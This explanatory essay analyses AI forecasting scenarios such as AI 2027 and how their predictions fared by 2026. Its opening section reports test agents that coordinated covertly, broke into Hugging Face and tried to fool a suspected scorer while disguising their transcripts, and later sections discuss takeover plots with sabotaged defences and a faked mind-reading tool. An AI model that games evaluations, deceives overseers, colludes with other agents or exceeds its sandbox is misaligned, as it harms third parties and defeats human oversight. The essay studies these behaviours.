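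Experiments have found that training a model on bad code can make it express contempt for humanity, a plot most critics would have called melodrama in a scenario written in 2024. But the experiments mostly measured answers to questions, and a model that says something villainous in a chat may not pursue it over weeks of work. The results make a human-like motive easier to explain, but the writer still has to say why the AI took on that role out of the thousands it had read about.

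### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent's task in the test, called ExploitGym, was to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw, which was impossible for perhaps 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

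Early accounts gave the agents a simple motive. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, a July post on Scott Alexander's blog, the AI thought that Hugging Face might have the answer key. In August, three outside researchers who had spent six days at OpenAI published a different account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It drew on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answers by a forbidden route, so they wanted to find out how the scorer worked and fool it. OpenAI was running no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

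The investigators had an AI label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could have several.

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions, or records of earlier attempts at the tasks.
- 66 wanted credentials or infrastructure that the group could share.
- 44 were exploring to see what turned up.
- 21 wanted to help their peers.

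The answer-key theory was therefore more incomplete than wrong. Solutions or earlier records were the main motive for roughly 30 of the 100, and the scorer was the main motive for about 60. The 66 agents that wanted credentials had a fair example of an instrumental goal, since many had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped more access would be useful. None of the categories is resentment, pride or a wish to be free.

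Some of what the agents did looks distinctly inhuman. They went to great lengths to disguise their actions in the transcripts but made little effort to disguise their chains of thought, where they discussed the cheating openly. A person covering up cheating probably wouldn't leave a written confession alongside the faked evidence. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents did this, but suggest that the reason may be that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. If so, the agents had learned to attend only to what affects a score.

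Other behaviour looks very human. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances, so that others would learn something about the scorer. When one hesitated, others pressed it to keep its word. It noted that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, then decided that fairness required it to go ahead. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists this altruism among five things she had got badly wrong beforehand, and describes the pressure as "very human".

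The behaviour has at least three possible explanations. The agents may have picked up comradeship from human writing. OpenAI may have trained it into them, since one researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. Or the volunteers may have had little to lose, because many believed they had already disqualified themselves. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one reasoned. "Sacrifice rational." The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so nobody has established which explanation is right.

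The evidence on motives has other weaknesses. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol did the labelling and also supplied about 5% of the attackers, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Nearly all the other attackers were copies of one unreleased model that OpenAI called "highly persistent", so the findings may not hold for other models.

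Published scenarios had come close to the main motive, scoring well on the metric. It is one of the six sources in Kokotajlo's supplement, where the three estimates were 50%, 5% and 20%. Cotra's 2022 report centers on it, describing an imaginary model called Alex that learns to do whatever earns a high rating. The supplement's reason for doubting this motive, that people aren't like that, now looks weak. So a scenario can go wrong by leaving out a motive because humans lack it, as well as by importing human motives. The if-else idea also fit the agents' behavior fairly well. Agents that knew the attack was out of bounds carried on with it, one of them reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Yet when one proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for data, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

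The altruism is harder to find in AI 2027, where the copies accept shutdown for a project they already share. The ExploitGym agents, by contrast, had separate tasks and no common project until they discovered one another. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger quoted in Platformer, wrote that readers would have dismissed the incident as "too on the nose" if someone had posted it as a story.

The incident also bears on Krier's objection. The agents were hardly a unitary entity. They quarrelled, overwrote each other's work and accidentally impersonated one another. But over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack, and none of them alerted a human. Separate systems with separate jobs can evidently act together on a large scale, so a scenario can include a coordinated attack without a single mind behind it. Krier could reply that these were mostly copies of one model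 taking the same test, and that a world of varied services would behave differently. The incident doesn't show whether it would.

Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, objects to telling the story in terms of motives at all. Dooms argues that anthropomorphism shields OpenAI's technical blunders from scrutiny and even earns the company admiration. The complaint is reasonable for coverage that dwells on rogue AIs and overlooks a leaky test environment. But Dooms mentions a better reward function as the remedy, and reward functions matter because they shape what a system will try to do. To fix the reward function, an engineer still needs to know whether the agents were seeking answers or targeting the scorer.

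We can test whether the incident supports AI 2027's plot by giving Agent-4 the motive these agents had. An AI that wants to pass its current test might well sabotage safety research that threatened its score, but it has no obvious reason to design a loyal successor or arrange a sham peace with China. Those parts of the plot require goals that extend years ahead and persist from one model to the next. The ExploitGym agents showed slight signs of such goals, since some passed their notes to newcomers before their own runs ended. Cotra thinks that another jump of the same size in ambition, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to try to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company. This forecast is about motives as well as abilities, so a scenario that relies on it has to explain what in the next round of training would make the agents want that foothold.

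## Why does the rest of the world stand still while the AI advances?

People who write AI scenarios spend most of their effort on the AI. AI 2027 gives progress multipliers for its AIs throughout 2027, and its panel of key figures for 2026 covers AI spending, AI power use, and OpenBrain's revenue and costs. It has no such figures for what hospitals, police forces or rival companies can do by then. Anything a writer forgets to update stays as it was on the day of writing, so a scenario can put a 2030 AI in a world that has otherwise not changed since 2025.

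In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, objects that the scenario's leading AI gains "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everybody else's capabilities "stay in roughly the same place". He also expects AI to progress more slowly than the scenario has it, but he sets that aside. He finds the lack of progress elsewhere incompatible with the scenario's own infographic, which by his account has cancer and ageing cured and mind uploading available by 2029. The main text is a little more modest, with "cures for most diseases" by late 2029. Yet in mid-2030 a biological attack silently infects almost everyone, which suggests that people's defences against disease are still about where they were in 2025.

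### Disease, hacking and persuasion

Buterin's argument about disease starts from technologies already in development in 2025: cleaner indoor air, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, and ways of strengthening the immune system. He suggests that these might cut the spread of an airborne disease by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, which multiply to 18, near the top of his overall estimate of 10 to 20. He says a reduction of that size would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

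We can check this with the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows only if that number is above 1. Textbooks usually put measles at 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut would lower that to between 0.67 and 1, so the claim holds, though only just at the upper end. A tenfold cut, the bottom of Buterin's range, would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, and measles would still spread among people with no immunity.

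The result also depends on how many infections happen where the air is cleaned. Suppose cleaner air reaches only the places where 80% of infections happen. The other 20% are unaffected, and a quarter of the 80% still happen, which leaves 40% of the original spread. Cleaner air then cuts spread by a factor of 2.5 instead of 4, the total reduction falls to a factor of about 11, and measles spreads again. Buterin could reply that his figures are far from the best achievable, as he says himself. A bigger problem is that an intelligent attacker, unlike measles, would plan around the air filters.

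Buterin's better argument doesn't depend on epidemiology. In the story, the leading AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. He reasons that if the strongest AI can do that, the second-strongest can put some sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings. These defences don't have to work perfectly. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking. This fits the AIs in the race ending, which care more about reliability than speed.

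Buterin disagrees with the common view that defenders against hacking can only patch holes as attackers find them. An attacker who alone has a superintelligent bug-finder will find plenty of bugs, but if everyone has one, developers can run it on their own code before releasing it. His evidence that bug rates are falling is thin, since the trend line comes from a survey he had an OpenAI research tool compile. But he also makes a good argument about AI 2027, which has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Either those copies can secure the systems that keep people alive, or superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

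AI 2027 partly agrees with him. In a note to the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues cite an older theory paper that they read as predicting that cyberdefence will eventually gain the advantage as AI improves. By December 2027 in that ending, OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, have reached a deadlock in cyberwarfare. So the two leading AI projects do advance their defences in AI 2027, but the scenario barely mentions anyone else's.

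Buterin wants people to have AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, as a defence against persuasion. A superintelligent persuader would then have to win over a person helped by an AI only slightly less clever than the persuader. Buterin doubts that everyone could have such an AI in time, so he would settle for the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the decisions having one.

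But the plot hardly depends on exceptional persuasion. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials trust it because its advice is good and because they had already decided that things were probably fine. Agent-5's evidence of its own safety includes a fake mind-reading tool that passes every test and then falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. An independent analyser could still help, but somebody would have to build one that could detect the fake, and officials would have to listen to it.

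Two sides with equally good AI may still be unevenly matched. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that defensive AIs have to obey the law and hostile ones don't. It adds that a single breach can defeat the whole defence if it occurs in a field that is enough for a takeover. If the defences against disease, hacking and persuasion each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all three would hold only 73% of the time. Buterin might accept those odds, because an attack with a 27% chance of success is a bad gamble for an AI that already has most of what it wants.

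### Who controls the defences?

Buterin gives three conditions for this to work. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and they must not all be controlled by Consensus-1, the joint successor that kills almost everyone. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

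Kokotajlo thinks nobody would be. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), posted the next day on the forum LessWrong, he wrote, "I don't see the contradiction." He imagines that in 2028 the leading AIs and their companies buy up, team up with or crush their competitors. Amazing technologies still arrive in 2028 and 2029, but nearly all of them come from AIs belonging to OpenBrain or DeepCent, which are pursuing misaligned goals. He called this his "headcanon", a fan's term for a belief about a story that the story never states. As far as he could remember, AI 2027 didn't say either way.

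The AI safety researcher Abram Demski wrote in the comments that if one of Buterin's defences stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or could make a bad version. Another researcher, Tom Davidson, asked whether they could do this without getting caught. OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts draw up their own list. A great idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious.

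Kokotajlo answered that if OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrations of power, they would be pioneering better corporate governance and lobbying to make it compulsory. They aren't, he said, yet this hasn't convinced everyone that they have bad intentions. In the same way, Consensus-1 could fund many showy defensive projects and neglect the ones that would work. Lukas Finnveden, also a researcher, pointed out that OpenAI probably would change course if the government and most of civil society demanded it, and that a united OpenBrain staff would have that kind of influence over its AIs. Kokotajlo conceded the point but said he was imagining a leadership that trusted its AI, with only a few junior employees worried, so an argument that had been about air filters was now about how much people at one company trust their AI.

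Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's post, doubted that people would build defences in time. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. If he's right, a scenario in which defenders do little may be a fair forecast of how institutions behave. But a writer who assumes that institutions are slow has to apply the assumption consistently. In AI 2027, governments waive red tape for robot factories, and new medicines get through the American drug regulator at unprecedented speed, though the process is "still excruciatingly slow". Slow institutions therefore can't fully explain why nobody in the scenario improves ventilation.

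### A missing step

The cures of 2029 and the helplessness of 2030 can both be true in AI 2027, because a health system under Consensus-1's control could cure cancer and still ignore a new infection. Buterin's charge of contradiction would hold if the scenario gave control of the new medicine to people who could use it against Consensus-1, but the scenario doesn't.

But the story drops OpenBrain's American rivals from the race ending without explanation. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power, DeepCent has 10%, and other American companies have about 50% between them. In July, those companies released models close to what OpenBrain had in January. In the slowdown ending, the president effectively shuts down the five biggest rivals' projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. In the race ending, nobody takes it from them, yet by 2029 Consensus-1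 "has no rival".

Kokotajlo's mergers would fill this gap. The scenario also depends on them, because a surviving rival that was capable and trustworthy could install Buterin's defences. Readers had to wait three months for the lead author to supply this assumption in a comment. The omission is a less serious fault than self-contradiction, since another paragraph or two in the scenario would have fixed it.

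The remaining disagreement is about who gets the technology. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, thinks AI 2027 puts OpenBrain too far ahead. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms argues that researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results, which helps trailing companies keep up. Harms expects competitors to be less than two months behind in January 2027 and expects no clear leader by August.

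Harms's best guess is still that humans lose control of the Earth, mostly in 2028, and Harms finds only the race ending realistic. So rivals can keep pace without making anyone safer. Buterin's defences also require at least one of those rivals to have an AI that people can trust. Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the front, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that. Finnveden worried that several misaligned AIs would cooperate and share the gains. Davidson replied that any one of them might do better by informing on the others, because humans have courts and contracts to back up a promised reward. Nobody in the exchange had evidence that could settle this, so the criticism that the leader's monopoly is implausible belongs in the weakest grade.

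*AI 2027* depends on humans losing control before the attack, but not on the attack going as smoothly as described. Kokotajlo admitted to a gut feeling that events would be "a lot less... clean", and said that the team had been under pressure to keep things simple and short. In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control of their future, and the attack comes about two and a half years later. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander argues that whoever gets superintelligence first has a strong incentive to use it right away, but the AIs in the race ending wait. The longer they wait, the more a reader needs to know what everyone else is doing.

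Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version in about five pages, running to 2035. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the loyal analysers, and when. One LessWrong user took up the idea in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a version inspired by Buterin. The challenge is fair, because a list of possible defences leaves out who pays for them and who objects. But the race ending has the same problem when rivals disappear from its story.

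### Voters, courts and parties

Scenario writers also tend to leave domestic politics unchanged, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo has accused AI 2040 of underrating it. AI 2027 does show the public reacting. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. By July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. After the leak in October, Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority. In the slowdown ending, "immense public pressure" is one of the two reasons the committee votes to slow down and reassess.

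In most of the story, however, the public's anger has little effect. Alexander's summary in *Introducing AI 2027* has both countries pursuing full automation "over public objections". The slowdown ending reaches the presidential primaries in March 2028, when voters mostly want AI to stop. Every candidate promises some mixture of beating China and staying safe, and none is described as offering to stop, though five months earlier many in the opposition party had called stopping AI their top priority. Politicians seldom all abandon a popular position just before an election, so this needed an explanation. The race ending goes from mid-2028 to 2029 without mentioning a presidential election. An election might have changed nothing, since Agent-5 was already advising the politicians and people were happy with how it had handled their job losses, but *AI 2027* never makes that argument.

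Friendship with AIs has no political effect in the story either. In July 2027, 10% of Americans, or about 34 million people, consider an AI a close friend, but no party tries to win their votes and nobody campaigns for the AIs' rights. Harms expects that by September 2027 many people could plausibly think that AIs are persons who deserve to be released, and that this belief would spread to the companies' staff.

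Harms thinks opinion usually shifts gradually and that most people will find clever reasons to dismiss AI, so the criticism isn't simply that the story needs more political reaction. In the story, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and Harms observes that the vast majority still aren't taking it seriously. Harms also finds the president, who defers to advisers from the technology industry, too sane and predictable. Critics who agree that the story's politics are wrong may therefore disagree about whether the public should be angrier or more indifferent.

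The events of 2026 offer a limited check on AI 2027. On 3 November, Americans voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution. AI 2027 was right that AI would be unpopular. But in the scenario, people mainly fear for their jobs and look to the federal government, and the chapter on late 2026 mentions neither the midterm elections nor any town that refuses a data centre. The votes don't show that local opposition slows AI down, since a company turned away by one town can try another.

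The legal system has also begun to react. On 16 November, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the *Los Angeles Times* story *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No judge delays anything in either ending of AI 2027. In the slowdown ending, when the president takes over the rival projects, their leaders agree not to sue.

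Kokotajlo and colleagues do explain why Congress and the courts don't stop OpenBrain. A footnote to February 2027 calls them too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too out of the loop. Whether they are too slow depends on how fast the AI advances. They have ten months between that footnote and the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control, and a lawsuit can easily take longer. But at the slow end of the authors' range, events take five times as long, so the ten months become fifty and last until April 2031, with a presidential election and a midterm along the way. Congress and the courts might still fail to act, but a lack of time would no longer explain why.

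## Have AI scenarios expected too little progress, or too much?

By December 2026, twenty months of AI 2027's story could be checked against events, and several people had compared the story with what happened. Others had checked an older story by Kokotajlo, as well as forecasts by experts, professional forecasters and the public. Their results differ, partly because scoring a story involves choices that change the score.

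### How to score a story

The scorer starts by listing the claims that have dates and could turn out false. Two careful readers will produce different lists. For *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which grades a story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, the evaluator made one list and had OpenAI's o3-mini model make another. The model found two predictions that the evaluator had missed. It also left out several, merged others, and listed a passage about Taiwan set in 2024 as a prediction for 2030.

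Next, the scorer has to decide what will count as a hit, preferably before the results are in. For example, AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the best actual score as 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1, less than a fifth of the predicted rise. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gives the same model 80%, about three-fifths of the rise. The higher figure comes from letting the model make several attempts at each problem and choose among them. The sentence containing the prediction doesn't specify which kind of score it means, so it can defensibly be graded either way.

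For the predictions with numbers in AI 2027, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means events are moving as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so growth that took two or three months in the story took about six in reality. Lifland, commenting on the blog Second Thoughts, put the pace at 44%.

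A multiplier can also be used to make a forecast. The story reaches January 2027 after 21 months. At 65% of the story's pace, 21 months of events would take 32 months, so the events of January 2027 would happen in December 2027. This assumes a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the resulting takeoff later by about another half-year to a year.

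Claims without numbers, such as "agents are unreliable," need separate grades because they can't be measured as a rate of progress. Some can hardly be graded at all. For example, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can score a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. The claims about Agent-4's motives have the same problem, so a good score on the story's revenue figures is little evidence that its claims about motives are right.

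### Where the 65% comes from

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that measurable progress was at about 65% of AI 2027's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest single training run. AI's coding time horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from their forecasting model, or 0.66 times the pace in an erroneous graph they had published.

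The overall figure depends on how one averages, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. If all 15 count equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. Averaging within each category first, then across categories, gives between 58% and 66%. Suppose, for example, that seven computing predictions are exactly on pace, while eight others, two in each of four categories, run at half pace. The average across predictions would be 73%, but the average across categories would be 60%.

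Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category average because they consider computing power less central than what AI can do with it. The category average also seems to me the better calculation, because seven predictions about one industry's chips are not seven separate tests.

 The choice matters for dates. At 84% the events of January 2027 arrive in May 2027, and at 58% they arrive in April 2028.

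The lowest score, 17%, was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts that the team had since lowered its estimate of uplift in April 2025, when the story begins. Uplift then rose about as steeply as the team had expected, rather than at a sixth of that rate, but it started lower. By the end of 2025 it had only reached the level they had originally estimated for April.

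In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70–90%, depending on the measures and the averaging. Some of the rise may come from a change of method, since they dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including SWE-bench, and the late-2025 computing predictions. But some of it is real. Lifland judged that valuations had caught up with the story by spring 2026, when it has the leading company worth $1 trillion. Revenue moved further ahead of the story, which gives the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

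A pace somewhat below 1 is also roughly what the team should have expected, since their medians were later than 2027.

Lifland and colleagues gave most of the claims without numbers good marks. For example, OpenAI released a new computer-using agent in July 2025, and such agents struggled to attract users, as they do in the story. "Coding Automation", the title of the chapter on early 2026, describes those months well. The chapter on mid-2026 did worse. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, and Lifland and colleagues think they would have heard if that had happened. They had also put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now estimate that the leading American company is at most two months ahead. That is closer to what Harms expected, and it makes it harder to accept that those rivals disappear from the race ending.

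### Outside graders

Authors who grade their own scenarios decide which claims count and how to read the vague ones. To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo published their spreadsheet and chose the less flattering average, but outsiders might still read the same claims differently.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone with no connection to the project, follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it rated 27 of them as confirmed (14), ahead (3) or on track (10), and the rest as behind (4), "emerging" (13) or not yet testable (9). However, it has no category for failed predictions. Its creator also writes that most capability predictions are running late, but only four predictions are rated as behind, so many of the late ones must be in other categories. The tracker also uses the AI Futures Project's own grading as one of its reference points, so it isn't a fully independent check.

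According to the tracker, dangers arrived before the general abilities that were supposed to produce them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws by itself. The tracker's match for this is Agent-2, which appears in the scenario in early 2027.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to AI 2027's timelines but didn't expect superhuman coders until 2032. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of its forecasters finds an "unnerving number of parallels" with events and moves that date to 2031. Some of the parallels are loose. FutureSearch compares OpenBrain sidelining or firing employees who sympathise with AI safety in the story to the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a federal judge blocked. Both involve politics and safety, but a government acting against a supplier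 is different from a company acting against its own staff. If FutureSearch had defined beforehand what would count as a match, this probably wouldn't have qualified.

*Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for the 2024 essay of the same name, states what evidence would reverse each verdict. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong. It lists two more as open and two as too early to grade.

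### What 2026 looked like from 2021

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* covers the 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly figures, 19 were right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share that was fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The evaluator spent about an hour on the grading and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, so this check is also rough and not wholly independent.

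For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review, makes about ten predictions a year and grades them a year later. Of 69 made since 2018, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Kokotajlo did at least as well predicting up to three years ahead, although nobody has checked whether the two sets of predictions were equally difficult.

The story's best predictions are about technology. In it, AI companies stop boasting about the size of their models and instead run them for longer, in "bureaucracies" of cooperating programs, which is a fair description of today's agents. Kokotajlo got some details wrong. For example, he expected developers to build such agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used maths, coding and web-research problems.

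The worst predictions in Kokotajlo's story are about society. It predicts that by 2026 AI propaganda is so effective that Western liberals and conservatives use separate versions of the internet. In an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo says he "basically missed this". He adds that the effect of propaganda might be as large as he predicted but hard to see, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. The effect on people's views may be hard to see, but separate internets would have been visible.

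Kokotajlo explains that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be on the political left and to moderate discussion accordingly. He assumed they would continue, with better tools, until conservatives left their platforms. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and other companies became neutral or changed sides. So he overestimated AI's effect on politics partly because he expected too little political change.

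The story also has chatbots run out of new customers in 2024. Kokotajlo predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk to them regularly by 2026, but the real figure was already in the billions. He expected AI to add nothing to economic growth by then, but now thinks it has added something.

Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, but journalists interview the one whose story came true. Because of this selection effect, finding out whether people in general expected too little or too much progress requires scoring everyone who wrote a prediction.

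### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people in 2022 for a tournament on long-term risks. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on mostly geopolitical questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did equally well overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. But they differed on AI. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

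Either percentage alone is weak evidence that a group was too sceptical. Someone who correctly gives ten events a 10% chance each should expect one of them to happen, and will look too sceptical if we examine only that one. The gap between the groups is better evidence, and it suggests that a good record in forecasting geopolitics didn't carry over to AI.

Todd's October 2026 comparison supports the same conclusion. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and experts somewhat less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

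The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which Todd had given a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September.

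Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and they aren't independent. When AI progresses quickly, maths scores, coding scores and revenue tend to rise together, so somebody who underestimated one probably underestimated them all. This fits Todd's own explanation that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress of 2024 would continue, and that the forecasts assumed a pace between that and the earlier, slower one.

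People who follow AI closely and expect a lot from it predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, reports on 421 of them. Half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (RE-Bench; human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
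| Very hard maths (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure for revenue, which explains part of their error. But even if they had tripled the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, as the bolder ones might have, they would have forecast only about $19 billion.

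### Ngo's gap between abilities and effects

Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise AI 2040, thinks forecasters misjudge how AI capabilities will change the world, which is a deeper problem than getting the speed wrong. If people ten or twenty years ago had been shown today's benchmark scores and asked to describe the world that goes with them, Ngo expects they would have described AIs with enormous political power, great scientific breakthroughs, or at least a collapse in office jobs. None of those had happened when Ngo wrote this in July 2026. So anyone who predicts that AI's power will soon rise sharply should explain why the next ten years won't fall short of expectations in the same way.

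Ngo offers three possible reasons for the gap. AI may rely more on memory than people do, and so look more capable on familiar tasks than it is on others. Some steps in deploying AI may be slow and hold up the rest. The third reason, which Ngo favours, is that having many clever individuals doesn't guarantee progress. Psychology has had brilliant researchers for decades, yet many of their findings did not replicate, and a million clever AIs might have the same trouble.

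Kokotajlo replied that his predictions about AI's effects had been fairly accurate, with errors in both directions. He said he had overestimated AI persuasion, but that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than AI 2027 predicted and AI had contributed more to economic growth than in either story. He added that using AI to speed up AI research is itself an effect on the world, probably the most important one, and that it was arriving early.

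Nobody can run Ngo's experiment, but Epoch AI's survey comes close. Its forecasters predicted the benchmark scores quite well, so their other forecasts show what they thought the world would be like with AI at that level. They expected about half the companies' actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Todd adds that most forecasters in 2025 expected no large effect on jobs or GDP by now, and there hasn't been one, which might have astonished people in 2006.

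One item on Ngo's list has since changed. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. This weakens the claim that high scores don't lead to discoveries, but it fits the idea of slow steps. Unlike a new drug, a mathematical proof needs no factory, customer or permit, and a computer can often check it.

Second Thoughts takes a middle position, arguing that AI revenue is astonishingly high for such a young technology but low for one as capable as the benchmarks suggest. Both can be true, but the second judgment depends on how much revenue one expects a given benchmark score to bring.

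### Too small and too large

Nearly every kind of forecaster underestimated AI revenue, and most also underestimated progress in mathematics and hacking. Some underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. Cotra's model of when transformative AI would arrive assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%, according to a retrospective by Alexander that a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of an easy task, where researchers had already made the simple improvements.

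Writers expected larger political and social reactions than occurred, at least on the schedule they gave. AI propaganda didn't divide the internet, and China didn't merge its laboratories. In the August grading, AI 2027's biggest error was its prediction of public concern. The team suspects the survey it used was a poor measure, because its members hear far more talk about AI than they did a year earlier. A commenter on Lifland and colleagues' post trusted the survey more, since people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. The commenter also recalled how little the public had reacted to the Hugging Face break-in. Another point in the discussion was that public concern doesn't make AI advance faster or slower, so it belongs in a grade for the story but not in an estimate of the pace of AI progress.

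Scenarios have overestimated the speed of some physical construction, but not all of it. Kokotajlo's 2021 story predicted that new chip factories would end the chip shortage in 2024, which was much too early, while AI 2027 was mostly right about how fast computing power would grow. A writer can't assume that building is always slow, or that success with data centres shows how quickly anyone could build robots.

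Overall, AI 2027 predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, and most forecasts by superforecasters and the public predicted slower progress than occurred. But the scores cover only the early part of AI 2027. One reader of Second Thoughts said it tells two stories, one in which life goes on much as usual until early 2027 and another in which AI then suddenly takes over most office work. Accuracy in the first story doesn't establish that the second is right. Lifland expects useful evidence to appear before that shift, if people look for it carefully.

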